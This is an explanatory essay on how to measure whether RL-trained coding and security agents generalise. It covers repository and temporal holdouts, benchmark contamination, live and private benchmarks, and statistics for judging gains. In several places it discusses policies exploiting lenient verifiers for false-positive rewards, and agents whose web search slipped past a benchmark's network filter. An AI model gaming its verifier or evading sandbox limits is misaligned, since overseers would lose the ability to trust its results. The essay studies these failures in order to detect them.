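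The paper's final experiment is a better test of transfer. The policy had to submit a repair to the real repository as well as the verified program, and SWE-bench's own tests graded the repair. The policy resolved 65 of the 109 held-out issues (59.6%) at the start and 79 (72.5%) at the end. Scores climbed fairly steadily over eight evaluations and were highest at the last, so the choice of checkpoint matters less here. The version without the helper model started at 62.4%, peaked at 68.8% and ended at 63.3%, almost no net gain.

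If all of those 14 extra repairs were in Django, the policy gained 30 points on the familiar project and nothing on the six unseen ones, but if all were in the unseen projects, it gained 23 points there and nothing on Django. Separate counts for the 47 Django tasks and the 62 unseen tasks would show where the gain occurred, and the logs of the existing runs should be enough to produce them.

Ma and colleagues also tested transfer beyond the two training benchmarks, using versions of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, for three verifiers. When the policy had to write both code and proof, its score rose from 67.9% to 92.4% in Dafny, from 40.7% to 54.4% in Nagini, and from 17.2% to 36.6% in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Neither Rust nor Verus appeared in training. This is good evidence that the policy learned something general about working with a verifier, but weaker evidence about large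 repositories, because each exercise asks for a single function.

### Generated security environments

Some security environments have no repository, because a program generates each one from a template. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Linux privilege escalation, in which an attacker with an ordinary account tries to gain full control of the machine as the root user. Ten generators each create machines with one kind of weakness, such as a password left in a file or a scheduled job that runs a script anyone can edit. The verifier checks whether the agent has read a random secret in a file that only root can open.

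Normann and colleagues' *value-disjoint* holdout uses the same ten generators as the training set but draws passwords, user names, file paths and program names from separate lists. In one family of weaknesses, for example, an attacker misuses an ordinary program that runs with root's permissions. The training machines used 24 such programs, and the holdout used three others. An audit found no values shared between the training set and the holdout. They also removed from both sets every value that appears in the Linux benchmark reserved for the final test, and scanned the training examples for any that remained.

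The model first learned from a stronger model's successful attempts, which brought it to 76% on the holdout. It then trained by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps with one of four reward functions. All four reward reaching root, and three add a bonus for efficiency.

| Reward | Best holdout success | Holdout success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Root access only | 88% | 83% |
| Plus a bonus for using fewer rounds | 90% | 75% |
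| Plus a bonus for taking less time | 90% | 87% |
| Plus both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Success on the training machines stayed high while holdout success fell, which Normann and colleagues read as overfitting to the training scenarios. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the smaller declines could be chance, particularly since the first column reports the best of ten checkpoints. The 15-point fall with the bonus for fewer rounds is too large for that explanation, and it left the policy no better than before reinforcement learning. The bonus gives more reward for success in round 2 than in round 10. The policy learned to try familiar attacks in its first round, before looking for evidence that they would work, and on the training machines they often did.

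The holdout has the same kinds of weakness as the training machines, so it corresponds to new tasks from a familiar project. A kind of weakness that no generator produces is closer to a held-out repository. Normann and colleagues deliberately left out one such weakness, membership in a machine's Docker group. Members can start containers, isolated environments that share the host's operating system, and can use one to take over the host.

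The final benchmark has 12 scenarios, and Normann and colleagues didn't use it to choose any checkpoint or setting. The selected model succeeded in all ten runs on each of the ten scenarios that resembled a training family. It also succeeded in every run on an eleventh, which had no direct counterpart in training, but the untrained model had already solved that one. On the twelfth, the Docker scenario, it succeeded in two of ten runs. It usually noticed that it had Docker access and gained root inside a new container, but didn't extend that control to the host. Overall, success rose from 40.8% before any training to 93.3%. A developer who saw only that average, or only the value-disjoint holdout, would have missed the failure to transfer. However, one scenario with ten runs provides little evidence about new kinds of weakness in general.

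### Projects the model already knew

Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model without this training, solved the Docker scenario in all ten runs. Normann and colleagues suggest that it already knew enough about Docker from pretraining on text and code. Such knowledge also weakens every split by repository. Ma and colleagues kept Flask, Requests and pytest out of reinforcement learning, but these are among the most widely used Python projects, so a model pretrained on large amounts of public code was very likely trained on their code.

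In the SchrodingerRepo study, Chen and colleagues tested what models remember of SWE-bench Verified before they open any files. Each model received a task's identifier and a small part of the issue. Human experts then revealed more in stages and looked for correct details that the prompt had not supplied. For every model, they found clear evidence of earlier exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and the model recalled part of the patch or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks on which a model only named the right file or function, which it might have done from general knowledge of Django. General knowledge is a much less likely explanation for recalling lines of the patch.

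Subtracting the score before training removes some of this advantage, since the policy could already recall the projects at that point. But reinforcement learning may teach the policy to rely more on recall, for example by opening the likely file without searching for the bug first. That habit would raise the score on Flask but fail on a company's private code. The held-out gain on famous projects would then overstate the gain on code outside the model's training data.

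Researchers could look for this effect by rewriting the held-out repositories with a system like SchrodingerRepo and testing the policy on them before and after training. If the policy improves less on the renamed repositories than on the originals, part of its gain would have come from familiar names. Chen and colleagues tested only finished models, so they could not compare results before and after training. Renaming also leaves the logic of a bug intact, so a policy that remembers the repair may still recognise where it belongs.

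## Temporal and private holdouts

Excluding Flask or pytest from reinforcement learning does not remove what the model learned about them in pretraining. A temporal holdout avoids this problem by using fixes newer than the training data. It can be built without inspecting that data, using only the date of the fix and the date the data ended, but either date can be defined in several ways.

### Which dates matter

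For an ordinary bug, a user opens an issue and the developers publish a fix days or months later. A model whose training data ends between the two dates may have read the issue, and perhaps a repair suggested in the comments, but it could not have memorised the accepted patch. Filtering by the date of the issue is stricter than filtering by the date of the fix, since the fix nearly always comes later.

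A vulnerability also has a disclosure date, when the maintainers publish an advisory or the flaw enters the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Maintainers often fix the flaw before disclosing it, so that users have an update to install by the time attackers hear of it. The fix may therefore be in the public repository for weeks before anyone announces its purpose. A model can learn the fix from there, so a disclosure date after the training cut-off does not prove that the model never saw it.

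A model's pretraining cut-off is the date of the newest text in its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning happens later and can use newer tasks, so it has its own cut-off. If the developer also trains the model on rollouts from a stronger model, the stronger model's cut-offs count too. Outsiders often know only the pretraining date, and some developers don't publish even that. The release date is a safe substitute if the developer doesn't update the model under the same name.

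Suppose a developer pretrains a model on data up to 31 March. A first reinforcement learning run uses tasks whose fixes became public by 31 May, and a second run, meant to improve the model further, uses tasks up to 31 August.

| Task | Issue opened or flaw disclosed | Fix public | Pretrained model | After first run | After second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug A | 10 February | 1 March | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
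| Bug B | 20 March | 15 April | Holdout | Exposed | Exposed |
| Flaw C | 10 July | 12 March | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Bug D | 2 June | 20 June | Holdout | Holdout | Exposed |
| Bug E | 3 September | 18 September | Holdout | Holdout | Holdout |

"Exposed" means that the fix may be in the training data. Flaw C would pass as a holdout until the second run if judged by its disclosure date, but its fix was public before pretraining ended. Bug D is a fair test of the model after the first run, but if the developer reuses it to measure what the second run added, the later score may reflect a fix learned in training. Only bug E is a valid holdout for all three versions.

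Leaving bug D off the list of training tasks is not quite enough to keep it usable as a holdout. A training task from the same project that starts from July code includes the June repair, so the policy can read the fix for bug D while working on that task.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified's tasks have been public since 2023, so newer models could have trained on them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination. To look for contamination, the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference fix and the tests, and could vary its prompts over 15 turns. A judge model graded how much task-specific detail each answer added, and another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the strongest cases.

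All three models could reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced the corrected validation pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a comment that an Astropy fix had deleted.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced results this strong, and a model that can recite a fix when pressed may not use it while working. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which is stronger evidence that memory affects scores. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

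Scores kept rising, and on 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the archived leaderboard in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, with 97.00%, leaving 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved. If about 82 tasks have serious faults, as OpenAI's audit implies, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of them. It may have memorized the original fixes or used later commits left in the containers, or the audit may have underestimated how well a strong model can guess what a test requires. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Epoch AI, a research group that still runs 484 of the tasks, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

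OpenAI also ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word.

### Benchmarks that add new tasks

A *live benchmark* replaces the fixed task list with a pipeline that keeps collecting recent fixes. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, one of the first live benchmarks for whole repositories. Its initial release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025, and the team planned monthly additions.

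SWE-bench-Live begins with 2,609 popular projects and collects issues and their fixes much as SWE-bench did. Getting each old snapshot to run is the slow part of building such tasks by hand, so SWE-bench-Live gives that job to an agent. The agent reads the project's setup files, picks a base container, installs the dependencies and keeps trying until the tests pass. Old code often breaks with today's packages, so the installer uses a proxy that offers only versions released by the snapshot's date. The pipeline then repeats SWE-bench's before-and-after test runs several times and drops any task whose results vary.

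With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands agent solved 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live and 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. Zhang and colleagues suspect overfitting to the older benchmark. But engineers screened SWE-bench Verified for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and nobody did this for SWE-bench-Live, so the new tasks may simply be harder to pass.

The dates support this second reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so fixes from early 2024 had a good chance of being in its training data and fixes from early 2025 had almost none. Its success rate still stayed roughly level across the five quarters. Having a fix in public code apparently didn't help much, though a famous benchmark could be different because people copy and discuss its solutions. The agent did slightly better on projects that SWE-bench had used (22.96%) than on the others (18.89%), even though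 the others were smaller. With only 216 tasks from the SWE-bench projects, the gap could be due to chance.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline at the cloud company Nebius. It started from about 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 working tasks. The first benchmark used 294 of them, from 169 repositories. Nebius runs every model itself five times, with the same simple agent and prompts, so a team can't raise its score with better agent software or by reporting its best run. The leaderboard marks a score as possibly contaminated if any of the issues is older than the model's release.

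Users compare models on slices of recent tasks. The scores below come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* summaries of the January and February 2026 slices.

| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
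| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |

Every model in the table gained 13 points or more, mostly because the tasks and rules changed. According to AI Productivity, a news site, Nebius replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on the length of the agent's context, and removed worked demonstrations from the set-up. These figures don't show how much of the rise came from the new rules and how much from easier tasks.

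Rankings within one slice avoid that problem, but the slices are small. In a slice of 57 tasks, each task is worth 1.75 points. AI Productivity treats a spread of nearly six points among models with similar SWE-bench Verified scores as a sign of how some of them got their Verified scores. That spread is only three to four tasks, too few to support an accusation of training on the answers.

A time slice also stops working as a holdout once developers can train on its tasks. In June, Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 of the leaderboard's tasks, sorted by month, for anyone to run. The original 294 tasks were part of a public release that Badertdinov and colleagues recommended for reinforcement learning. The same company's pipeline now produces much more training material. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) released 32,079 ready-to-run tasks in 20 languages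 from 3,617 repositories, and more than 120,000 others built from pull requests. A developer who trains on all recent public fixes can hold out only the fixes that appear afterwards.

### Harder months and easier months

A model may do worse on new tasks because it has never seen them or because they are harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose reference fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files. Even a few more large fixes in a month's tasks would lower the score, and the drop could be mistaken for the effect of removing contamination.

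The remedy is to compare two models whose cut-offs fall on either side of a date. Take early tasks, which became public after the older model's cut-off but before the newer one's, and late tasks, which neither model can have seen. If late tasks are harder, both models should do worse on them. Contamination would raise only the newer model's score on the early tasks. An estimate of its effect is

C = (N_early − O_early) − (N_late − O_late)

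where N is the newer model's score and O the older one's. Badertdinov and colleagues did not calculate this, but their results allow a rough version with two releases of DeepSeek-V3.

| | Tasks from January 2025 | Tasks from March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 release | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 release | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Lead of the newer release (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 |

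C is 2.6 − (−0.6), or 3.2 points. The older release scored slightly higher on the later tasks, while the newer release did not, as would happen if the January tasks were contaminated. But the published run-to-run errors give C a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true value could well be zero. The dates are also only a rough guide to contamination, because the newer release came out on 24 March, after some of the "late" tasks had appeared, and its training data may have ended long before January.

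The other models in the study tend to follow the same pattern. On average, the four released before March 2025 improved by 1.9 points between the two slices, while the nine entries for later models barely changed. Some of those nine entries are the same model run with and without extended reasoning. GPT-4.1 had the largest fall, from 31.1% to 26.7%.

The method assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally, which is doubtful when one is much stronger. Two releases of the same model are therefore a better pair than two competing models. Another control is to change the repositories instead of the tasks. In the SchrodingerRepo study, rewriting the repositories lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score on SWE-bench Verified but not on newer tasks.

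### When a vulnerability became public

Dates matter more in security, where a claim that an agent discovered a flaw depends on nobody having described it before. This issue affects MobileCybench, a benchmark of 13 Android apps, because it can reward agents for exploiting flaws that were unknown when its developers built it. An agent submits an attack, and the evaluator replays it and runs hidden *probes*, each of which checks one security property. For example, one probe checks whether another app has changed the location that a phone reports to its owner's home-automation server. A triggered probe proves that the attack works, but the agent may have read about the flaw rather than discovered it.

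Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOBILECYBENCH*, therefore compared the publication date of every public CVE in these apps with the models' training cut-offs. The cut-offs ranged from December 2025 for GPT-5.5 to May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.2's developer does not publish a cut-off, so the team used July 2026, when it ran the model, as an upper bound.

One successful attack clearly failed the check. GPT-5.6 Sol got past the login on a July 2022 version of the server for ownCloud, a file-storage service, by exploiting a flaw in the handling of pre-signed web addresses. That flaw had been public since November 2023, more than two years before the model's cut-off in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues count the attack as a real exploit but not as a discovery. They had deliberately chosen older versions of a few apps because those versions still had the flaws they wanted to test for.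 That choice makes the benchmark repeatable, but it also makes it more likely that a flaw was public before a model's cut-off.

A training cut-off only guards against memorized answers. An agent with web access can read an advisory published that morning, so for these agents the date of the run matters instead. The team searched the available transcripts of 124 successful runs and found four in which the agent had fetched a page about a known vulnerability. All four were attacks on ownCloud by agents with open network access. Agents without the source code had restricted network access. In 15 of their successful runs, they tried to look up public source code, but the network blocked every attempt.

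The location flaw mentioned above is better evidence of discovery. Nobody had reported this flaw in the Home Assistant app, and GPT-5.5 found it with a training cut-off about five months before the fixed version, 2026.5.3. Opus 5 also exploited it, but its training data ended in May 2026, and the version number suggests that the fix came out that month, so the dates don't rule out that Opus 5 had seen the fix. The agents' attacks reproduced 19 vulnerabilities, 18 of which were previously unreported ones that the team had found while building or running the benchmark.

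### New flaws that resemble old ones

Even a flaw that nobody had reported may closely resemble one in the training data. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much carries over from known flaws to later ones. It studies OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to its files and command line. The researchers split 446 security advisories for the program by publication date at 1 April 2026. They used the 229 earlier advisories to write 77 search rules for two code-scanning tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. They collected the other 217 only after finishing the rules, and tested the rules on them once.

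| Rules | Earlier 229 advisories detected | Later 217 detected | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, general rules | 25.3% | 21.7% | −3.6 |
| Semgrep, with the new rules | 65.5% | 66.8% | +1.3 |
| CodeQL, general rules | 12.2% | 13.8% | +1.6 |
| CodeQL, with the new rules | 79.0% | 75.1% | −3.9 |

The general rules control for difficulty because nobody wrote them with these advisories in mind. Their performance changed about as little as that of the new rules, so the later advisories were not much harder or easier, and the new rules kept nearly all their advantage.

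However, the standard for detection was generous, because a rule set got credit for an advisory if it flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed. When Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of the new rules' findings in the current code by hand, only six were real problems. Rules that flag a lot of code will score well on advisories from before and after any cutoff date. The experiment also tested hand-written rules, and 77 such rules can memorise far less than a language model can.

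The two sets are similar. All the advisories concern one program, and the later ones appeared within about six weeks of the split. The same kinds of mistake recur throughout, with 77 cases of bypassed authorisation, 31 of file paths that escape their intended folder and 30 of injected commands. Sixteen advisories concern incomplete denylists, which are lists of forbidden inputs that omit a dangerous one. If the developers respond by adding only that input, the next omission becomes a new vulnerability with a new date, and anyone who knows the old advisory already has most of the information needed to find it.

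Incomplete repairs, as in the rawspeed decoder, and copied code can also leave variants behind. The new rules did worse mainly on command injection, where two CodeQL queries matched a narrower form of shell call than the later advisories contained.

A policy trained on the March flaw could therefore find the April one without learning much about flaws in general. Evaluators could compare each new task's weakness type and affected files with those in earlier advisories for the same project, and report close matches separately.

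### What privacy adds

A temporal holdout can stop being a valid test within months, once its tasks enter the next model's training data. A private holdout stays valid for as long as its tasks are secret, so its owner can score several generations of models on them. Secrecy also prevents developers from tuning prompts and agent software to the tasks, a practice that Badertdinov and colleagues describe as a common source of overfitting on SWE-bench.

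A private holdout gives less protection when its tasks come from public code. SWE-Bench Pro's 858 held-out tasks are secret, but a model may have seen the fixes in training because they are in public repositories. Tasks written from scratch avoid this. OpenAI gives the example of GDPVal, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. The company calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

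Using a private set gradually exposes its tasks. To score a closed model, the evaluator has to send the tasks to the developer's servers. Each rollout gives the developer the issue, every file the agent opens and the finished patch, which together form a worked solution if the patch is correct. A contract can forbid the developer to keep this data, but the evaluator can't easily check compliance. The evaluator can avoid sending the data by running the model on its own machines, but only if the model's weights are published. Agents can also leak tasks through web search. In the MobileCybench study, the models' built-in search bypassed the benchmark's network filter, so sealing the sandbox would not stop an agent from including task details in a query.

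Scores leak information about a holdout set more slowly than direct access to its tasks does. A developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best one is fitting the model to the set without seeing any tasks, and this happens faster if the evaluator reports a result for each task.

Evaluators also publish examples to explain what a benchmark measures. OpenAI's article about SWE-bench Verified prints task descriptions and reference fixes in full, where any web crawler can collect them. This does no harm to a benchmark that OpenAI was abandoning, but publishing tasks from a private benchmark would spoil them. OpenAI advises benchmark builders to password-protect their files and include *canary strings*, unique markers that keep a document out of training data only if developers filter for them.

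Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because it had access to both sets. A private set with as many faulty tests would just look difficult, and developers might spend months on failures that the tests caused.

Automatic screening is not yet a good replacement for outside review. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict how human reviewers would rate each task. On 413 ratings, it predicted the clarity of the issue correctly 79% of the time, but always choosing the most common rating would have been right 80% of the time. For the soundness of the tests, it was right 67% of the time, against 56% for always choosing the most common rating. The second version of their pipeline instead has three models rate each issue and keeps a task only if all three rate the issue clear enough.

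A reasonable compromise is to keep the current tasks private and release them once newer ones have replaced them, as Nebius does with its monthly slices. Outsiders can then look for faulty tests in the old slices and estimate how common they are in the current one. The estimate is reliable only if the pipeline has stayed the same, and any faults they find come too late for the scores already published.

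## Measuring held-out performance after further training

A developer with a sound private holdout can score a policy, train it for another month and score it again. The second score will probably be higher, but some of the rise may come from changes in the evaluation software, luck, or picking the best of many checkpoints, and some may be skill that works only on the training projects.

The right precautions depend on whether the extra training used more steps on the same tasks, new tasks, or a repaired verifier. More steps on the same tasks raise the risk of memorization. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks that required tools such as spreadsheets and calendars. Performance stopped improving and then fell as training repeated the tasks a second and third time, and they suggest that new tasks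 may help more than extra passes.

New training tasks can come from a project reserved for evaluation or from the period covered by a date-based holdout, and those evaluations then no longer measure held-out performance. Training on new tasks can also make the model worse at earlier kinds of task, so the developer should keep testing those. This loss may be small. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, 2026) reports that training on one environment after another improved performance on the later ones with little forgetting of the earlier ones.

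Repairing a verifier changes what the reward curve measures. Suppose the old verifier passes 60% of rollouts and the repaired one passes 52% of the same rollouts. The curve drops 8 points at the switch although the policy is the same. If the curve then climbs to 58%, the policy has gained 6 points on the new scale, but the curve is still lower than before the repair.

Most projects mix these changes, and scores from only the start and end of training show their combined effect. The developer should therefore save and score a checkpoint at every change. *MiMo-V2.6* reports such scores for a 9-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi released alongside its larger ones. On Xiaomi's own coding benchmark, the original model scored 19.5%. Imitating rollouts from the larger models raised that to 51.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 59.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for only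 about a fifth of the total gain.

### The protocol

1. Before training resumes, decide which tasks will count, how to choose the final checkpoint, and how large a loss on old tasks would be acceptable.
2. Score the old and new policies with the same agent software, the same limits on steps, tokens and time, and the same number of attempts.
3. Grade both with a verifier that has never set the reward.
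4. Measure the gain on the training tasks with the training verifier, on the training tasks with the independent verifier, and on unseen repositories with the independent verifier.
5. Calculate the margin of error from whole repositories instead of individual tasks, and repeat the training run if there is enough money.
6. Choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report the score on another, which stays closed until the end.

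### The same conditions before and after

The *agent harness* is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and runs its commands. Changing the harness can affect a score more than months of training do. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Qwen3.5-9B solves between 36.4% and 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of seven harnesses it runs in. A developer who upgraded the harness between two measurements could record a 20-point gain without any training.

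Copying the original model's score from a leaderboard is risky even when the harness is nominally the same. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code and tested it on DeepSWE. The public leaderboard gave the original model 31.0%, but their own run with the same harness gave 26.5%. Their trained model scored 43.4%, a gain of 12.4 points over the leaderboard score and 16.8 over their own baseline. They put the smaller gain in the headline. Their own run is the better baseline for measuring what training added, because both models then share the same servers and settings.

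The developer also needs a rule for counting runs that crash. On a version of Terminal-Bench with 74 tasks, eight of the trained model's runs failed because of the harness. Excluding those runs, as Mehta and colleagues did, gives 8 passes in 66 runs, or 12.1%, while counting them as failures gives 10.8%. Either rule is defensible if the developer picks it in advance and applies it to both policies.

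The number of attempts matters at least as much. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to recover from its own failures. After a patch fails the tests, the system resets the repository and shows the model the failed patch and the test output before the next attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, the paper compared the untrained model with one trained with ordinary GRPO and one trained with this method.

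| Policy | Solved at the first attempt | Within 2 attempts | Within 11 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.9% | 36.3% | 61.1% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 70.7% |
| Gain of FC-SWE over the untrained model (points) | 13.8 | 16.5 | 9.6 |

The untrained model with eleven attempts easily beats both trained models with one. The gain from the same training also ranges from 9.6 to 16.5 points depending on the number of attempts, so a report should state that number next to every gain. The first column best measures independent problem-solving. In the other two, the policy has read the output of the benchmark's own tests, so those tests are no longer hidden. Liufu and colleagues therefore call the later results "verifier-assisted recovery".

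Limits on tokens and time can also hide or create a gain. Xiaomi's large models generally used more tokens as their scores rose, so a tight limit would have shown a smaller improvement. Mehta and colleagues' coding model instead took fewer steps after training, with the median per DeepSWE task falling from 150 to 98. Reporting the average tokens and time used per task alongside the score helps readers distinguish a better policy from one that has learned to keep working longer.

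Once a repaired verifier sets the reward, it can't also serve as the independent check in step 3. The simplest solution is to write two sets of new tests during the repair and give only one to the training system. A different person or method should produce each set, because randomly splitting one suite would leave the same gaps in both halves.

### Splitting the gain

Suppose a developer follows these steps and gets the following scores:

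| Tasks | Verifier | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Training verifier | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Training tasks | Stricter, independent verifier | 34% | 56% | 22 |
| Unseen repositories | Stricter, independent verifier | 30% | 38% | 8 |

The training curve shows a gain of 30 points. Under the stricter check, the gain is 22 points, because the other 8 came from wrong programs that the training verifier accepted. Another 14 points come from real repairs, but this improvement doesn't extend beyond the training tasks and their repositories. The remaining 8 points carry over to code the policy has never trained on.

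Final scores alone would overstate overfitting because they include gaps that existed before training. The policy started out scoring 4 points lower on unseen repositories than on the training tasks, probably because the unseen repositories are harder, and ended 18 points lower. Similarly, disagreement between the two verifiers grew from 6 points to 14.

The 14-point part combines the effects of memorizing tasks and of becoming familiar with their repositories. A fourth measurement, on new tasks from the training repositories, would separate the two. If the gain there were 17 points, 22 − 17 = 5 points would come from memorizing individual tasks and 17 − 8 = 9 from familiarity with the repositories.

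The split depends on two assumptions. The first is that the stricter verifier is right whenever it rejects a patch, but stricter suites also reject sound code. Zhang found that about half of the apparent false positives in MBPP were sound. Having people read a sample of the rejected patches would show how much of the 8 points is real. The second assumption is that a point on one set of tasks equals a point on another, but the size of a gain depends on how close the policy was to passing. Mehta and colleagues found that the median failed DeepSWE run of their untrained model already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Slightly more careful work turns many such failures into passes, but the same improvement might barely show on tasks the policy fails completely.

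To control for difficulty, the developer could train a second copy of the policy on the "unseen" repositories and hold out the original training repositories. Each group would then be familiar code for one copy and unfamiliar code for the other, but this would take twice the compute.

Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model allows a partial split with real data. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi trained it by reinforcement learning in four harnesses, then tested it in those four and in three others (Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent). Averaging the published scores gives these gains from reinforcement learning:

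| Evaluation tasks | Four training harnesses (points) | Three unseen harnesses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own benchmark, with the same kinds of task as the training set | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The gain is smaller on unfamiliar tasks and, for the first two benchmarks, with unfamiliar harnesses. It is 2.0 points for the least familiar tasks and harnesses, about a quarter of the 7.4 points for the most familiar. All 21 combinations of benchmark and harness improved, so some of the gain transfers. The table does not measure false positives, because it includes no second verifier for the same tasks.

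### Two hundred tasks that count as 69

The 8 points on unseen repositories need a margin of error. The usual formula assumes tasks are independent, but tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a policy that cannot work out how a project runs its tests may fail all twenty of that project's tasks.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if two tasks from one repository are no more alike than two from different repositories, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m tasks in each repository, the variance of the average grows by the *design effect*:

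D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 200 tasks split evenly across 10 repositories, the number of tasks per repository, m, is 20. If the correlation between results on tasks in the same repository, ρ, is 0.1, the design effect D is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the 200 tasks carry as much information as 200 / 2.9, or about 69, independent ones.

In the worked example, a rise from 30% to 38% on 200 tasks is a rise from 60 solved tasks to 76. If the new policy solves 24 tasks that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one solved, treating the tasks as independent gives a gain of 8 points with a 95% margin of about 5.4 points, so the interval excludes zero. If the changes are correlated within repositories at ρ = 0.1, the margin widens to about 9 points, and the gain might be zero.

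Here ρ is the correlation between changes in outcome, not between the outcomes themselves. A repository that is hard for both policies adds little to ρ, because the difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one result from the other. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and a developer should estimate ρ from the data or avoid the formula by resampling. To resample, the developer draws ten repositories at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, recalculates the gain, and does this a few thousand times. The spread of these gains gives the margin. With only ten repositories the estimate is rough, so it's worth reporting the gain for each repository as well.

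Adding tasks from the same ten repositories soon stops helping, because the effective number of tasks can never exceed 10 / 0.1 = 100. Spreading 200 tasks over 100 repositories instead gives an effective number of 182. By the same formula, SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks from 11 repositories would count as about 97, and DeepSWE's 113 tasks from 91 repositories as about 110. DeepSWE could therefore be more informative about transfer to new code, even though it has fewer tasks.

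Resampling repositories also leaves out variation between training runs, since a second run with a different random seed would produce a different policy. Liufu and colleagues average their main results over three seeds, but these only vary how the finished policy samples its answers, and they trained each method only once. Sampling also affects the scores. FC-SWE solves 41.7% of tasks at the first attempt on average, but 43.2% in a test with one seed, and its lead over GRPO is only 2.9 points. Researchers need several complete training runs of each method to establish that one beats another by so little, as in Zhang's experiment with five.

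### Showing that nothing got worse

Sometimes the aim is to check that a change hasn't reduced held-out performance. A developer who adds Rust tasks wants the policy to repair Python as well as before, and one who adopts a cheaper verifier wants the policy to be no worse as a result. Finding "no statistically significant difference" isn't enough to show this, because a test with too few tasks will rarely detect a difference even when there is one.

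A *non-inferiority test* assumes that the new policy is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. The developer chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, in advance and concludes that the new policy is non-inferior only if the data rule out a loss that large. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the Python score falls by 0.5. If the standard error is 0.6, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.6, or about 1.5 points, and the policy passes. If the standard error is 1.2, the bound is about 2.5 points, and the test is inconclusive.

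The margin has to be small compared with the gain from training. Zhang used a margin of 1.5 points in an experiment where training added about 2. Testing a small margin takes many tasks. If 16% of tasks change outcome between the two policies, as in the example above, a test with a 2-point margin needs about 1,100 independent tasks even when the measured loss is zero. Averaging several runs of each task reduces this number, because some of the changes are due to chance. Many coding benchmarks are too small to support a claim of "no regression" at this precision, and an accurate report would give the upper bound on the loss instead.

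### Reading the curves

During a long run, the developer can plot the training reward and the held-out score on one chart. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out score stays flat, the policy may be exploiting the verifier or memorizing tasks, or the held-out set may be too small or too hard to show real progress.

Regrading helps to explain why held-out performance stays flat while training reward rises. The developer keeps the patches from the training rollouts and runs the independent verifier on a sample from each stage of training. If that score is flat too, the rising reward came from false positives. If it rises with the reward, the policy is solving the training tasks properly, and either the skill isn't transferring or the held-out set can't show the improvement. Scoring the policy on easier tasks from unseen repositories would test the second possibility.

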